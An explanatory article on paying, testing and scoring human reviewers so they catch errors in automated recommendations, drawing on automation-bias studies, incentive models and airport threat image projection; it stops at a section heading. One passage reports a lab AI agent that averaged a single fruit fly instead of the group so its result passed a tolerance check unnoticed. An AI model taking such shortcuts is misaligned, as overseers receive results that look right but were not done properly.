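# Incentives that reward correct disagreement with automated systems

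## What correct disagreement is and why ordinary scores miss it

Many organisations let software propose a decision and ask a person to approve it. A program scores a loan application, marks a patch on an X-ray or flags an insurance claim, and an employee approves or changes the result. The program's proposal is the *recommendation*, and the employee is the *reviewer*. Organisations keep the reviewer because a person who looks at the case may notice some of the software's mistakes.

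Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst, and Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms amount in practice to rubber stamps. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI, cites both. A reviewer who approves every recommendation adds nothing to the software's accuracy, and the employer often cannot tell from its records that this is happening. Incentives for correct disagreement are meant to fix this by testing, scoring or paying reviewers so that they gain from finding the software's mistakes but not from objecting at random.

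Suppose a company has several hundred applicants for one job. Its recruitment software analyses each candidate's answers and gives a red, amber or green score. A hiring manager sees a red score and clicks "reject". The score is the recommendation, the manager is the reviewer, and the click is the sign-off. If the manager instead reads the answers, decides that the software has undervalued the candidate and invites her to an interview, that is an *override*, a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

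Whether an override was good depends on the *ground truth*, the right answer to the case, which someone has to establish independently of both the software and the reviewer. The recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or override it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
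| **Recommendation wrong** | Missed error | Correct override |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same four boxes under other names, calling a correct override "corrective overriding". The table assumes two possible answers. When there are more, as with the graded categories that radiologists give to mammograms, a reviewer can override a wrong recommendation with another wrong answer.

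The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. It ignores every case in which the software was right, so it needs a second figure for wrongful overrides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines *overreliance* as accepting wrong recommendations and *underreliance* as rejecting right ones. The same reviewer can make both errors. The pair of terms goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 about the misuse and disuse of automation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists separate causes for underreliance, including distrust after the machine's past errors and an inflated view of one's own skill.

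### Two reviewers, 10,000 cases

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewer A accepts every recommendation. Reviewer B overrides 120 recommendations, 80 of which were wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 9,800 | 9,760 |
| Wrongful overrides | 0 | 40 |
| Missed errors | 200 | 120 |
| Correct overrides | 0 | 80 |
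| Agreement with the system | 100% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 40% |

Agreement is the easiest of these figures to collect, because the database already holds the recommendation and the final decision, and no ground truth is needed. A manager who reads high agreement as a sign of good work will rank A first and may ask B to explain 120 overrides. Requiring a minimum number of overrides does not help either. A reviewer who overrode 120 cases at random would have the same 98.8% agreement as B, but would on average correct two or three errors and spoil about 118 right decisions.

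Accuracy correctly ranks B above A, but by only 0.4 of a percentage point. The gap is small because a reviewer's accuracy is the system's accuracy plus the net gain from overriding, which for B is 98.0% + (80 − 40)/10,000. Even a flawless reviewer could add only two points. Accuracy also gives equal weight to catching an error and spoiling a right answer, however different their consequences. Had B made 80 wrongful overrides instead of 40, both reviewers would score 98.0%, though B would still have caught 80 errors that A let through. If a missed error is a missed tumour and a wrongful override is an extra scan, few hospitals would consider the two reviewers equally good.

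In practice, the gap between A and B may not show up, since few employers know the right answer to all 10,000 cases. Suppose an employer has experts recheck 500 decisions by each reviewer. They should expect to find about 10 mistakes from A and 8 from B, but chance in which decisions are picked moves each count by about three, so A would look more accurate than B roughly one time in four. A bonus based on such a small difference gives reviewers little reason to check cases carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) argues that the bonus has to grow as errors get rarer to produce the same effort.

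### The same four boxes in an experiment

B is a good reviewer, perhaps better than real ones tend to be. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or valuing used cars, to judge whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings, each with a language model's verdict. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on 75% of them, as judged by three car experts who had not seen its verdicts.

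Participants overrode the model in 30.5% of trials, correctly in 9.7% and wrongly in 20.8%. They caught about 39% of the model's errors, close to B's figure, but also rejected more than a quarter of its right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right about 75% of the time, while the best of the four groups in the experiment was right 66.9% of the time. Participants were lay people paid a fixed £2.50 whether or not they answered correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained claims assessors. Still, the results suggest that simply urging people to disagree more could make decisions worse.

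In the experiment, accuracy and catch rate also moved in opposite directions. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. This second group was right more often (66.9% against 61.8%) but caught a smaller share of the model's errors (35.4% against 43.8%). Its members had mostly just accepted the model's advice more often, which raises accuracy when the advice is right three times in four.

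The catch rate did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = .218). When the groups were pooled, people who saw the separate verdicts caught 35.8% of mistakes, compared with 41.9% for those who did not (p = .040), which is suggestive but not strong evidence. People who saw the separate verdicts also accepted right advice more often, and the evidence for that was much clearer. On these figures, an employer choosing between the two displays on accuracy alone would have picked the one under which people caught fewer mistakes.

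Researchers often use accuracy too. Raees and Papangelis chose 22 experiments because each measured whether people relied on advice appropriately. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, and 8 underreliance.

### Automation bias

Knowing that someone missed an error does not tell us why. One possible cause is *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag or to act on wrong advice that it gives. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they already thought well of AI.

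Expertise does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The second number in each pair is a catch rate, so even the very experienced readers missed more than half of the errors. However, the system was simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the later cases, far more often than the 2% in the example of A and B.

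Reviewer A might have made some of those misses without the machine. In other cases, A might have reached the right answer and dropped it on seeing the recommendation. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting only the cases where a wrong output overturns a right judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, explains that they proposed this count because it separates automation bias from other errors of thought.

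Measuring correct disagreement also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected one by having participants decide first, so much of the laboratory evidence concerns people who had at least looked at the case. Ordinary workplaces seldom have such a record, and some reviewers, such as a hiring manager who clicks "reject" at the sight of a red score, form no first judgment at all.

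### Nominal review in hiring and in the laboratory

The hiring example is close to what the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found when it talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The key finding of its report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), is that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers thought their processes had enough human involvement because they required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand.

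The ICO chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software scores each candidate red, amber or green and shows the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, which require extra safeguards under UK law. Its test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, or merely applies the system's output.

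So review within one hiring round can be real for some candidates and nominal for others. Nobody reads the cases with red scores, so nobody notices when the software has wrongly given one to a good candidate. The company doesn't find out later either, because it never learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. Even if reviewers caught most of the unsuitable candidates whom the software scored green, that catch rate wouldn't measure how many good candidates the software wrongly scored red.

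The employers volunteered for these conversations, and the ICO says it was not conducting an audit or investigation. It did not count how many red scores were wrong, so the share of wrong scores that reviewers caught is unknown. The conversations are good evidence that employers can mistake a click for a review, but weaker evidence of how common this is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

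AI agents, programs that plan and carry out the steps toward a goal using other software, make the reviewer's job even harder. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, say that oversight becomes nominal when a user has a pause button or an approval prompt but lacks the information to use it well. In one of their examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and a user who wanted to check their work would have had to read a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users grow complacent.

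Their own fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory that tests such agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent used a single fly instead of the whole group. By chance that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only when they went back through the steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". This is one anecdote from one laboratory, and it doesn't show how often reviewers accept such results. In the four-outcome table, accepting this result was a correct acceptance if ground truth means only the right number, but a missed error if it also includes the right method. Whoever scores the reviewer has to decide which definition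 applies before counting anything.

### Four ways to make the review count

Reviewer A's employer lacks both a set of cases in which it knows the recommendation was wrong and an incentive for A to look for wrong recommendations. Four designs are meant to supply one or both.

- **Seeded cases.** The employer places test cases with known answers, unannounced, among the ordinary work and records how the reviewer handles them; in some versions the system shows a *planted wrong recommendation* on purpose.
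- **Blind first judgments.** The reviewer records a judgment on the case before seeing the recommendation.
- **Agreement audits.** Someone independently rechecks a sample of the cases in which the reviewer accepted the recommendation.
- **Credit for correct overrides.** The employer builds scores or bonuses that reward a reviewer for overriding a recommendation that was wrong and getting the case right.

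## Why paying reviewers for accuracy buys less scrutiny as the system improves

Paying reviewers for each correct final decision gives them less reason to read carefully as the software improves. When the software is usually right, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation already collects almost all of the available money, and careful reading earns more only in the rare cases the software gets wrong.

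Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, named this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in a 2025 working paper. According to an article that an editor at the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, wrote partly with AI, people who review a reliable system spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as the system improves. In a conversation reported in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon said that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

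### The reviewer's calculation

Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li model a general version of the problem in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The system's recommendation is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, which the employer cannot see, from 0 (accepting whatever the screen shows) to 1. Effort costs the reviewer c(e), and each extra unit costs more than the one before. The reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation with probability q(e), the catch rate, which rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. A final decision is wrong only if the system errs and the reviewer misses the error, so accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

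Unlike real reviewers in the used-car experiment, reviewers in this model never change a correct recommendation to a wrong one. This simplification overstates their accuracy, but it isolates their choice of how hard to look.

Suppose the system errs with probability p, a reviewer who exerts effort e catches an error with probability q(e) = e, and that effort costs the reviewer c(e) = e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct decision, the reviewer's expected gain per case is R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2. Extra effort raises expected pay at rate Rp and the cost of effort at rate e, so the reviewer chooses e = Rp. If p falls to a tenth of its value and R stays the same, effort also falls to a tenth. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p.

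| System's error rate (p) | Pay per correct decision (R) | Expected pay per case at effort 0.5 | Expected pay per case at zero effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, the effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per case and brings in an extra 0.25. The reviewer would earn the rest by accepting every output. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases and a 2% error rate, R would have to be 25 to induce effort 0.5. A reviewer who accepted everything would earn 245,000. One who worked at effort 0.5 and caught half of the 200 errors would earn 247,500, about 99% of which is pay for the system's own accuracy.

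Whether an employer should want effort of 0.5 depends on how much harm a missed error does. At p = 1%, that effort prevents one wrong decision in every 200 cases. Preventing each one costs the reviewer 25 in effort and the employer 9,950 in accuracy pay. At p = 0.1%, the two figures are 250 and almost a million. So in a wide range of cases, checking is worth the reviewer's effort but not the accuracy pay needed to get it.

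According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon expect firms in that position to do one of three things: hold back from advanced tools, rely on the software alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The article also says firms do better with software that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the worked example, suppose a system errs on 1% of cases overall, but all its errors fall in one recognisable tenth of the work, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The employer can then pay R = 5 on those cases alone, and the average cost over the whole workload is about 0.48 per case, compared with 49.75 when the errors could be anywhere.

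### Spot checks and other payment rules

The first result of Yin, Su and Li covers every scheme in which pay is linear in the number of correct decisions and the reviewer is indifferent to risk. Expected pay must then satisfy E[W] ≥ C/p, where W is pay and C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants.

This result also applies to random spot checks, which save the experts' time but don't reduce the expected pay. Suppose the employer checks a random 5% of cases and pays R only for the correct ones among them. The reviewer's effort is now 0.05 × R × p, so R has to be twenty times larger to produce the same effort, and the reviewer collects it a twentieth as often. At p = 1%, the employer would pay 1,000 for each checked decision that was right, and the expected cost would still be 49.75 per case.

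The second result covers any rule that pays more when more decisions are right, including rules that set accuracy thresholds or compare a reviewer with other reviewers. Yin, Su and Li find that expected pay must satisfy E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)), where μ converts money into satisfaction for the reviewer and μ⁻¹ converts it back. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, the bound is C log(1/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

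Pay can respond to effort only through accuracy. When the system is nearly perfect, extra effort changes accuracy by an amount proportional to the system's error rate, p, so pay has to rise more and more steeply as accuracy nears 100%. Adding up those increases gives a lower bound on expected pay that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, far more slowly than C/p. In the worked example, this bound is about 0.58 per case at p = 10%, 1.15 at 1% and 1.73 at 0.1%.

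The proof requires a single payment rule to keep the reviewer working at every error rate. An employer who can change the rule as the software improves is less constrained. If p = 1% and the employer pays 82 for each batch of 100 cases with no wrong final decision, and nothing for any other batch, a risk-neutral reviewer will again choose effort of about 0.5. About 61% of batches will then earn the bonus, so the expected cost is roughly 50 per batch, or 0.50 per case. At p = 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for each batch of 1,000 cases gives the same cost per case.

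So the second result rules out one fixed rule for all systems, but not a contract that the employer keeps adjusting. The batch bonus, though, requires the employer to know the right answer to all 100 cases, and a reviewer who misses one error loses the whole bonus, including the reward for errors caught earlier in the batch.

### Fines for missed errors

Yin, Su and Li assume that pay is never negative, which economists call limited liability. Without this assumption, the paradox disappears from the worked example. A bonus that is lost after one mistake is already close to a fine. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Sun, 2026) also assumes limited liability, in a model where AI disproportionately lowers the cost of merely satisfactory work.

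If the employer charges a fine F for each missed error, the reviewer now sets e = Fp, so F must be e/p. For effort of 0.5, that means 5, 50 or 500 at the three error rates, the same as for R. But the reviewer pays a fine only when the system errs and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − e). The expected fine is therefore e(1 − e), or 0.25 per case, however reliable the system is. A wage of 0.375 per case would cover both the expected fines and the effort. After collecting the fines, the employer would spend an average of 0.125 per case, which equals the cost of the effort.

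Few employers could use such a scheme. At p = 0.1%, one missed error would cost the reviewer the wages for about 1,300 cases. A reviewer working at effort 0.5 would miss one error in 2,000 cases on average, but some would miss two or three by chance. Most people would want a much higher wage to accept that risk, and labour law in many countries restricts wage deductions for mistakes.

The employer would also need extremely reliable ground truth. Suppose an expert rechecks the decisions and wrongly marks 1% of the correct ones as errors. At p = 0.1% and effort 0.5, only 0.05% of final decisions are wrong, so reviewers would receive about 20 mistaken fines for every deserved one.

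It is also not obvious that the reviewer should be the one penalized for an error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a Wharton survey that asked more than 1,000 business leaders about consequential errors by AI agents. About a quarter blamed the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team.

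### Recruiters with better and worse software

The calculation above assumes that reviewers work out what their effort is worth. The closest test of whether real people do this is Dell'Acqua's experiment with professional recruiters, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters on a freelance platform to screen 44 job applications each for a post that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested its participants' mathematics, so he knew which candidates were good enough. He paid recruiters their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 that depended on accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without software or with software that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told those with software how accurate it was. The first 12 applications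 were practice, with feedback after each, and the remaining 32 counted.

Recruiters with the 75% software spent longer on each application and opened more of the candidate's details than those with the 85% software, though the difference was clearest for time. They were also less likely to follow the recommendation. The formula e = Rp predicts this, since the bonus was the same for everybody and the weaker software left more errors to find.

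The evidence that recruiters with the weaker software made better decisions is less solid. Dell'Acqua measured accuracy both as the share of correct yes-or-no decisions and on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiter's confidence. This group did better on both measures, but the difference was statistically significant only on the ten-point scale. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage. They did worse than inexperienced ones when the software was good or perfect, because they overrode it more.

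Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with any of the three kinds of software did better on average than those with none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI at all. The comparison with no AI contradicts Dell'Acqua's results.

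Dell'Acqua's model explains how better software could produce worse decisions. His reviewer checks a case only if the machine's signal leaves enough doubt, and a check always gives the right answer. The reviewer checks everything when the machine is useless and has no need to check when it is perfect, so decisions are worst somewhere in between. The pay example follows the same pattern. With R fixed at 4, the reviewer gives full effort when the system errs on 25% of cases, and no final decisions are wrong. At a 15% error rate, effort is 0.6 and 6% of final decisions are wrong. At 1%, effort is close to zero, but only 0.96% of final decisions are wrong.

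In that example, a small improvement in the system makes final decisions worse only if the reviewer is catching more than half of its errors. Neither the car buyers nor the very experienced radiologists caught that many. If they are typical, better software will usually improve decisions overall, but people will catch fewer errors. An employer who cares mainly about average accuracy might accept that, but a hospital that keeps a radiologist to find the tumours the software misses probably should not.

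Dell'Acqua did not vary the bonus, so his experiment shows effort falling at constant pay but not how much extra pay would restore it. He suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. A single bonus rate may also not suit a whole team. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that arbitrarily small differences in how well workers verify can lead to sharply different behaviour.

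### Slackening that pay does not explain

Reviewers can stop looking even when no money is involved. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students, taking part for course credit, flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, and the rest had to notice the events themselves. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

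The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events, 88.67 against 83.68. Their accuracy was higher even though they were less vigilant, as with the car buyers who saw more detailed verdicts. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although Skitka had told them that the aid could err and the gauges never did. They estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. A reviewer who calculated as in the model would have checked more because of this underestimate. Skitka compared an aid with no aid, so the experiment doesn't show how vigilance changes as an aid improves.

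Recent work suggests that effort also varies from case to case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* finds, in an online fact-checking experiment, that people reduced their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own judgment. A reviewer can therefore put in less effort and still override the system, which complicates the simple picture in which a reviewer who makes no effort accepts the recommendation. Alex Moehring, Cachon's fellow guest in the Wharton conversation, said that radiologists similarly underweighted an AI tool that outperformed roughly three-quarters of them, and did no better with it than without it.

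Habit may matter as well. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his experiments came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation, and that this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors when such a system later gave wrong guidance. The size of the effect is hard to judge because his opinion article gives no numbers. If reviewers also lose skill at checking, q(e) itself falls, and the same effort catches fewer errors. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in theory that more AI assistance can lower productivity when workers' skill depends on how they use it.

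### Holding reviewers accountable

An employer who can't fine reviewers can still make them answer for their results. Psychologists tested this kind of accountability on people using automation in the 1990s, with mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In an analysis the researchers did afterwards, performance depended on whether pilots reported feeling accountable.

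*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also tied the benefit to people who saw themselves as accountable. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people.

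The pilots' result only weakly supports a policy of accountability. The experiment did not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more. It therefore gives little reason to think that an employer can change what reviewers do just by telling them they are responsible for errors.

Accountability also depends on being able to trace errors to the reviewer. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who accepts everything may work for weeks before making a mistake, and the employer may never discover it. Yin, Su and Li therefore propose planting wrong recommendations among the ordinary work, so that the chance of meeting one depends on how many the employer plants, not on p.

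## Threat image projection: how airports seed test cases and what the scores measure

Airports have been planting test cases among ordinary work for more than twenty years. They use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. Real bombs are so rare at checkpoints that an airport could not judge its screeners by how many they find. With TIP, the airport decides how often a test image appears.

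The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 passage by the psychologist Donald Broadbent on the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

### One bag through the machine

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe a European airport where screeners rotate between four checkpoint positions, usually about every 20 minutes. Screeners log in with a personal ID when they take the X-ray position, so every response goes on their own record.

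Suppose the software selects a backpack on the belt and merges a knife from its library of stored images into the picture of the backpack at a random position. The screener, who has a limited time to react, sees a backpack that seems to contain a knife. According to *Rapiscan Threat Image Projection*, a product page from the manufacturer Rapiscan Systems, airport managers can change the time limits, the frequency of the fakes and the mix of threat categories.

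If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the software immediately displays a message that the knife was a projection. She then has to inspect the backpack again without the knife, because it may also hold a real prohibited item. If she does not react in time, the software displays a message that she missed a projected image. Her colleagues open a bag only when she presses the button and the software has projected nothing. They then search it by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

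| | Screener presses the button | Screener lets the bag through |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake item in the image** | Hit: she gets a message and looks again without the fake | Miss: she gets a message |
| **No fake item in the image** | Non-TIP alarm: she gets a message and colleagues check the bag | No entry in the log |

The usual score is the *hit rate*, the share of projected items that the screener finds.

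The X-ray machines at this airport had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners had no recommendation to accept or override. TIP therefore tested their vigilance, meaning whether they kept searching the images properly, and not whether they would disagree with a machine that had marked a bag as safe. An employer whose staff review software recommendations can still learn something from it about how many seeded cases it takes to score one person and whether that score relates to real work.

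### Projected items and prepared bags

Screeners at a cabin baggage checkpoint can see the passengers and their luggage, so the software has to insert the fake item into the image of a bag that is really on the belt. Screeners of hold baggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that is not on the belt. Experts can prepare these images in advance, some with a bomb in the bag and some without.

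Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that airports can measure false alarms only with prepared bags. When a cabin screener presses the button on a bag without a projected item, the log shows a non-TIP alarm whether she was wrong or found a real knife. The log also omits the harmless bags that she correctly let through. The airport knows that a prepared bag is harmless, so pressing the button is a false alarm and letting the bag pass is a correct clearance.

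The hit rate alone can mislead because a screener can raise it by flagging more bags. Suppose two screeners each find 90% of the fakes, but the first raises false alarms on 2% of harmless bags and the second on 15%. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to assess how well someone tells targets from harmless items, separately from how readily they say "target". It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. The first screener has a d′ of about 3.3 and the second about 2.3. If the second screener cut her false alarm rate to 2% but her d′ stayed the same, her hit rate would fall to about 60%.

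Real screeners differ in this way. In the cabin data that Hofer and Schwaninger analysed, screeners' rates of non-TIP alarms ranged from 0% to 19%. Buser and colleagues had the same difficulty twenty years later. Their airport's system gave them only total counts of the bags that screeners rejected without a projected item, and many of those rejections were for bottles over 100 ml or electronics that passengers had left in their bags. A bonus for cabin hit rates therefore partly rewards pressing the button, and the extra searches take up the time of passengers and the rest of the team.

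In office work, the employer can usually count the equivalent error, wrongful overrides, by seeding cases in which the automated recommendation is right and recording whether the reviewer overrides it.

### Libraries, insertion rates and pass marks

The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 images each. At least 600 images in each library showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Each item had four images from different angles, so a library held about 250 items. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images each year. It aimed to project an item onto 2.9% of bags, within the 1% to 4% that Buser and colleagues report as general practice.

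Governments set much of the policy on threat image projection. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) calls for a minimum and a maximum share of bags with projected threats, feedback to the screener, and a library that authorities enlarge and refresh so that screeners do not learn to recognise the images. The figures are in a secret annex, on the grounds that publishing performance requirements could help someone get round the controls. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the images approved for aviation screening equipment. The contractor QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the UK programme for over 20 years.

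EU rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate is below a threshold, and many airports let them return to the X-ray position only after they pass an image test. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their TIP results, so TIP is one of the few settings where employers already attach incentives to seeded cases.

The written rules in the United States are similar. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening there, has a secret target score. Its local directors must check TIP results every month and send screeners who fall short to remedial training. TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, an archived public page, describes daily testing and a network that automatically sends new images to every X-ray monitor.

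GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no TIP data to TSA for 2013. Some had new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible with TIP, and TSA had switched TIP off on them for an extended period. Older machines could not upload results automatically, and some airports did not submit them by hand. TSA also had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. Officials at all ten airports GAO contacted said their directors used the scores to decide on training, so the failure was mostly in national oversight. But TSA was using incomplete data to decide which images to keep, removing easy ones and rechecking those that screeners often missed.

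### How many fakes it takes to score one screener

Before an airport retrains or rewards screeners based on their scores, it needs to know how much of those scores is luck. One screener may get a machine gun lying flat in an almost empty bag, while another gets a bomb behind a laptop. Psychologists call a score *reliable* when repeating the measurement would rank people in much the same order. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so at a reliability of 0.7, chance accounts for the other 30%.

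Hofer and Schwaninger made one of the first estimates of how reliable TIP scores are. They studied 333 cabin screeners, who got a projected item in about one bag in 50, over seven months and compared each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. The correlation was only .19 for a single month of data and .33 for all seven. Correlations between successive periods of one to three months were between .32 and .58, still too low for judging individuals. In a parallel study of 74 hold baggage screeners, who got a prepared image about once in 30 bags, the even-odd correlation was much higher, at .70 after one month and .94 after 16 months.

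The difference may come from the prepared images, which keep the bag, the bomb and its position the same for every screener, or from the harder hold baggage library. Police experts had selected 64 bombs for that library, and each one appeared in eight bags of different difficulty. The cabin screeners had practised for weeks on the library used in their study and found nearly everything, so their scores were all close to the maximum and difficult to rank. Because the two studies differed in both respects, they cannot show which mattered more. Neither study accounted for how many fakes each screener had seen.

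Buser and colleagues analyzed 1,199,838 TIP events, each consisting of one fake item and one response, from 728 cabin screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They divided the data into half-years because airports and authorities often assess TIP scores over six months. Within each half-year, they paired each screener's consecutive events, randomly split each pair between two groups, and correlated the two groups' hit rates across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

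The aim was to see whether reliability grew with the number of events as the *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long should have reliability

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁).

In the first half-year, 93 events gave a reliability of 0.7. With 159 events the test is 1.71 times as long, so r₂ = (1.71 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.71 × 0.7) = 1.197 / 1.497, or 0.80. The formula works because real differences between screeners stay the same however many fakes they see, while the variance from luck is inversely proportional to that number. At a reliability of 0.7, the variance from real differences is 7/3 times the variance from luck. A reliability of 0.8 requires a ratio of four, which takes 12/7, or 1.71, times as many events. A reliability of 0.9 requires a ratio of nine, which takes almost four times as many events as 0.7.

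The observed reliabilities followed the formula closely, so a trial with a few dozen cases per person is enough to estimate how many cases the full seeded test will need. That number depends heavily on the period, however.

| Half-year | Events for 0.7 | Events for 0.8 | Events for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2015 | 93 (16% of screeners had too few) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| January–June 2019 | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
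| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues conclude that a score needs roughly 100 fakes to reach a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners find fewer than 90% of them. Textbooks on testing recommend 0.7 only for rough sorting or for comparing groups. For decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. In the last half-year, four in five screeners saw too few fakes to reach even 0.8, and nobody saw enough for 0.9.

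Suppose an airport retrains everyone who scores below 75%, and a screener's true hit rate is 80%. If the airport scores her on 93 events, she will fall below 75% by chance about one time in ten. With 357 events, this will happen about one time in a hundred. At a projection rate of 2.9%, she would have to inspect about 3,200 bags to encounter 93 events and about 12,300 to encounter 357.

Airports process bags quickly enough to reach such numbers. The average screener in the study saw 345 fakes per half-year. A loan officer who reviews 40 applications a day, 3% of them seeded, would need about 80 working days to see 93 seeded cases and well over a year to see 357. The exact number needed would be different, since it depends on how much loan officers vary, but individual scores are hard to obtain when work is slow unless far more than 3% of cases are seeded.

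### Why the scores became less reliable

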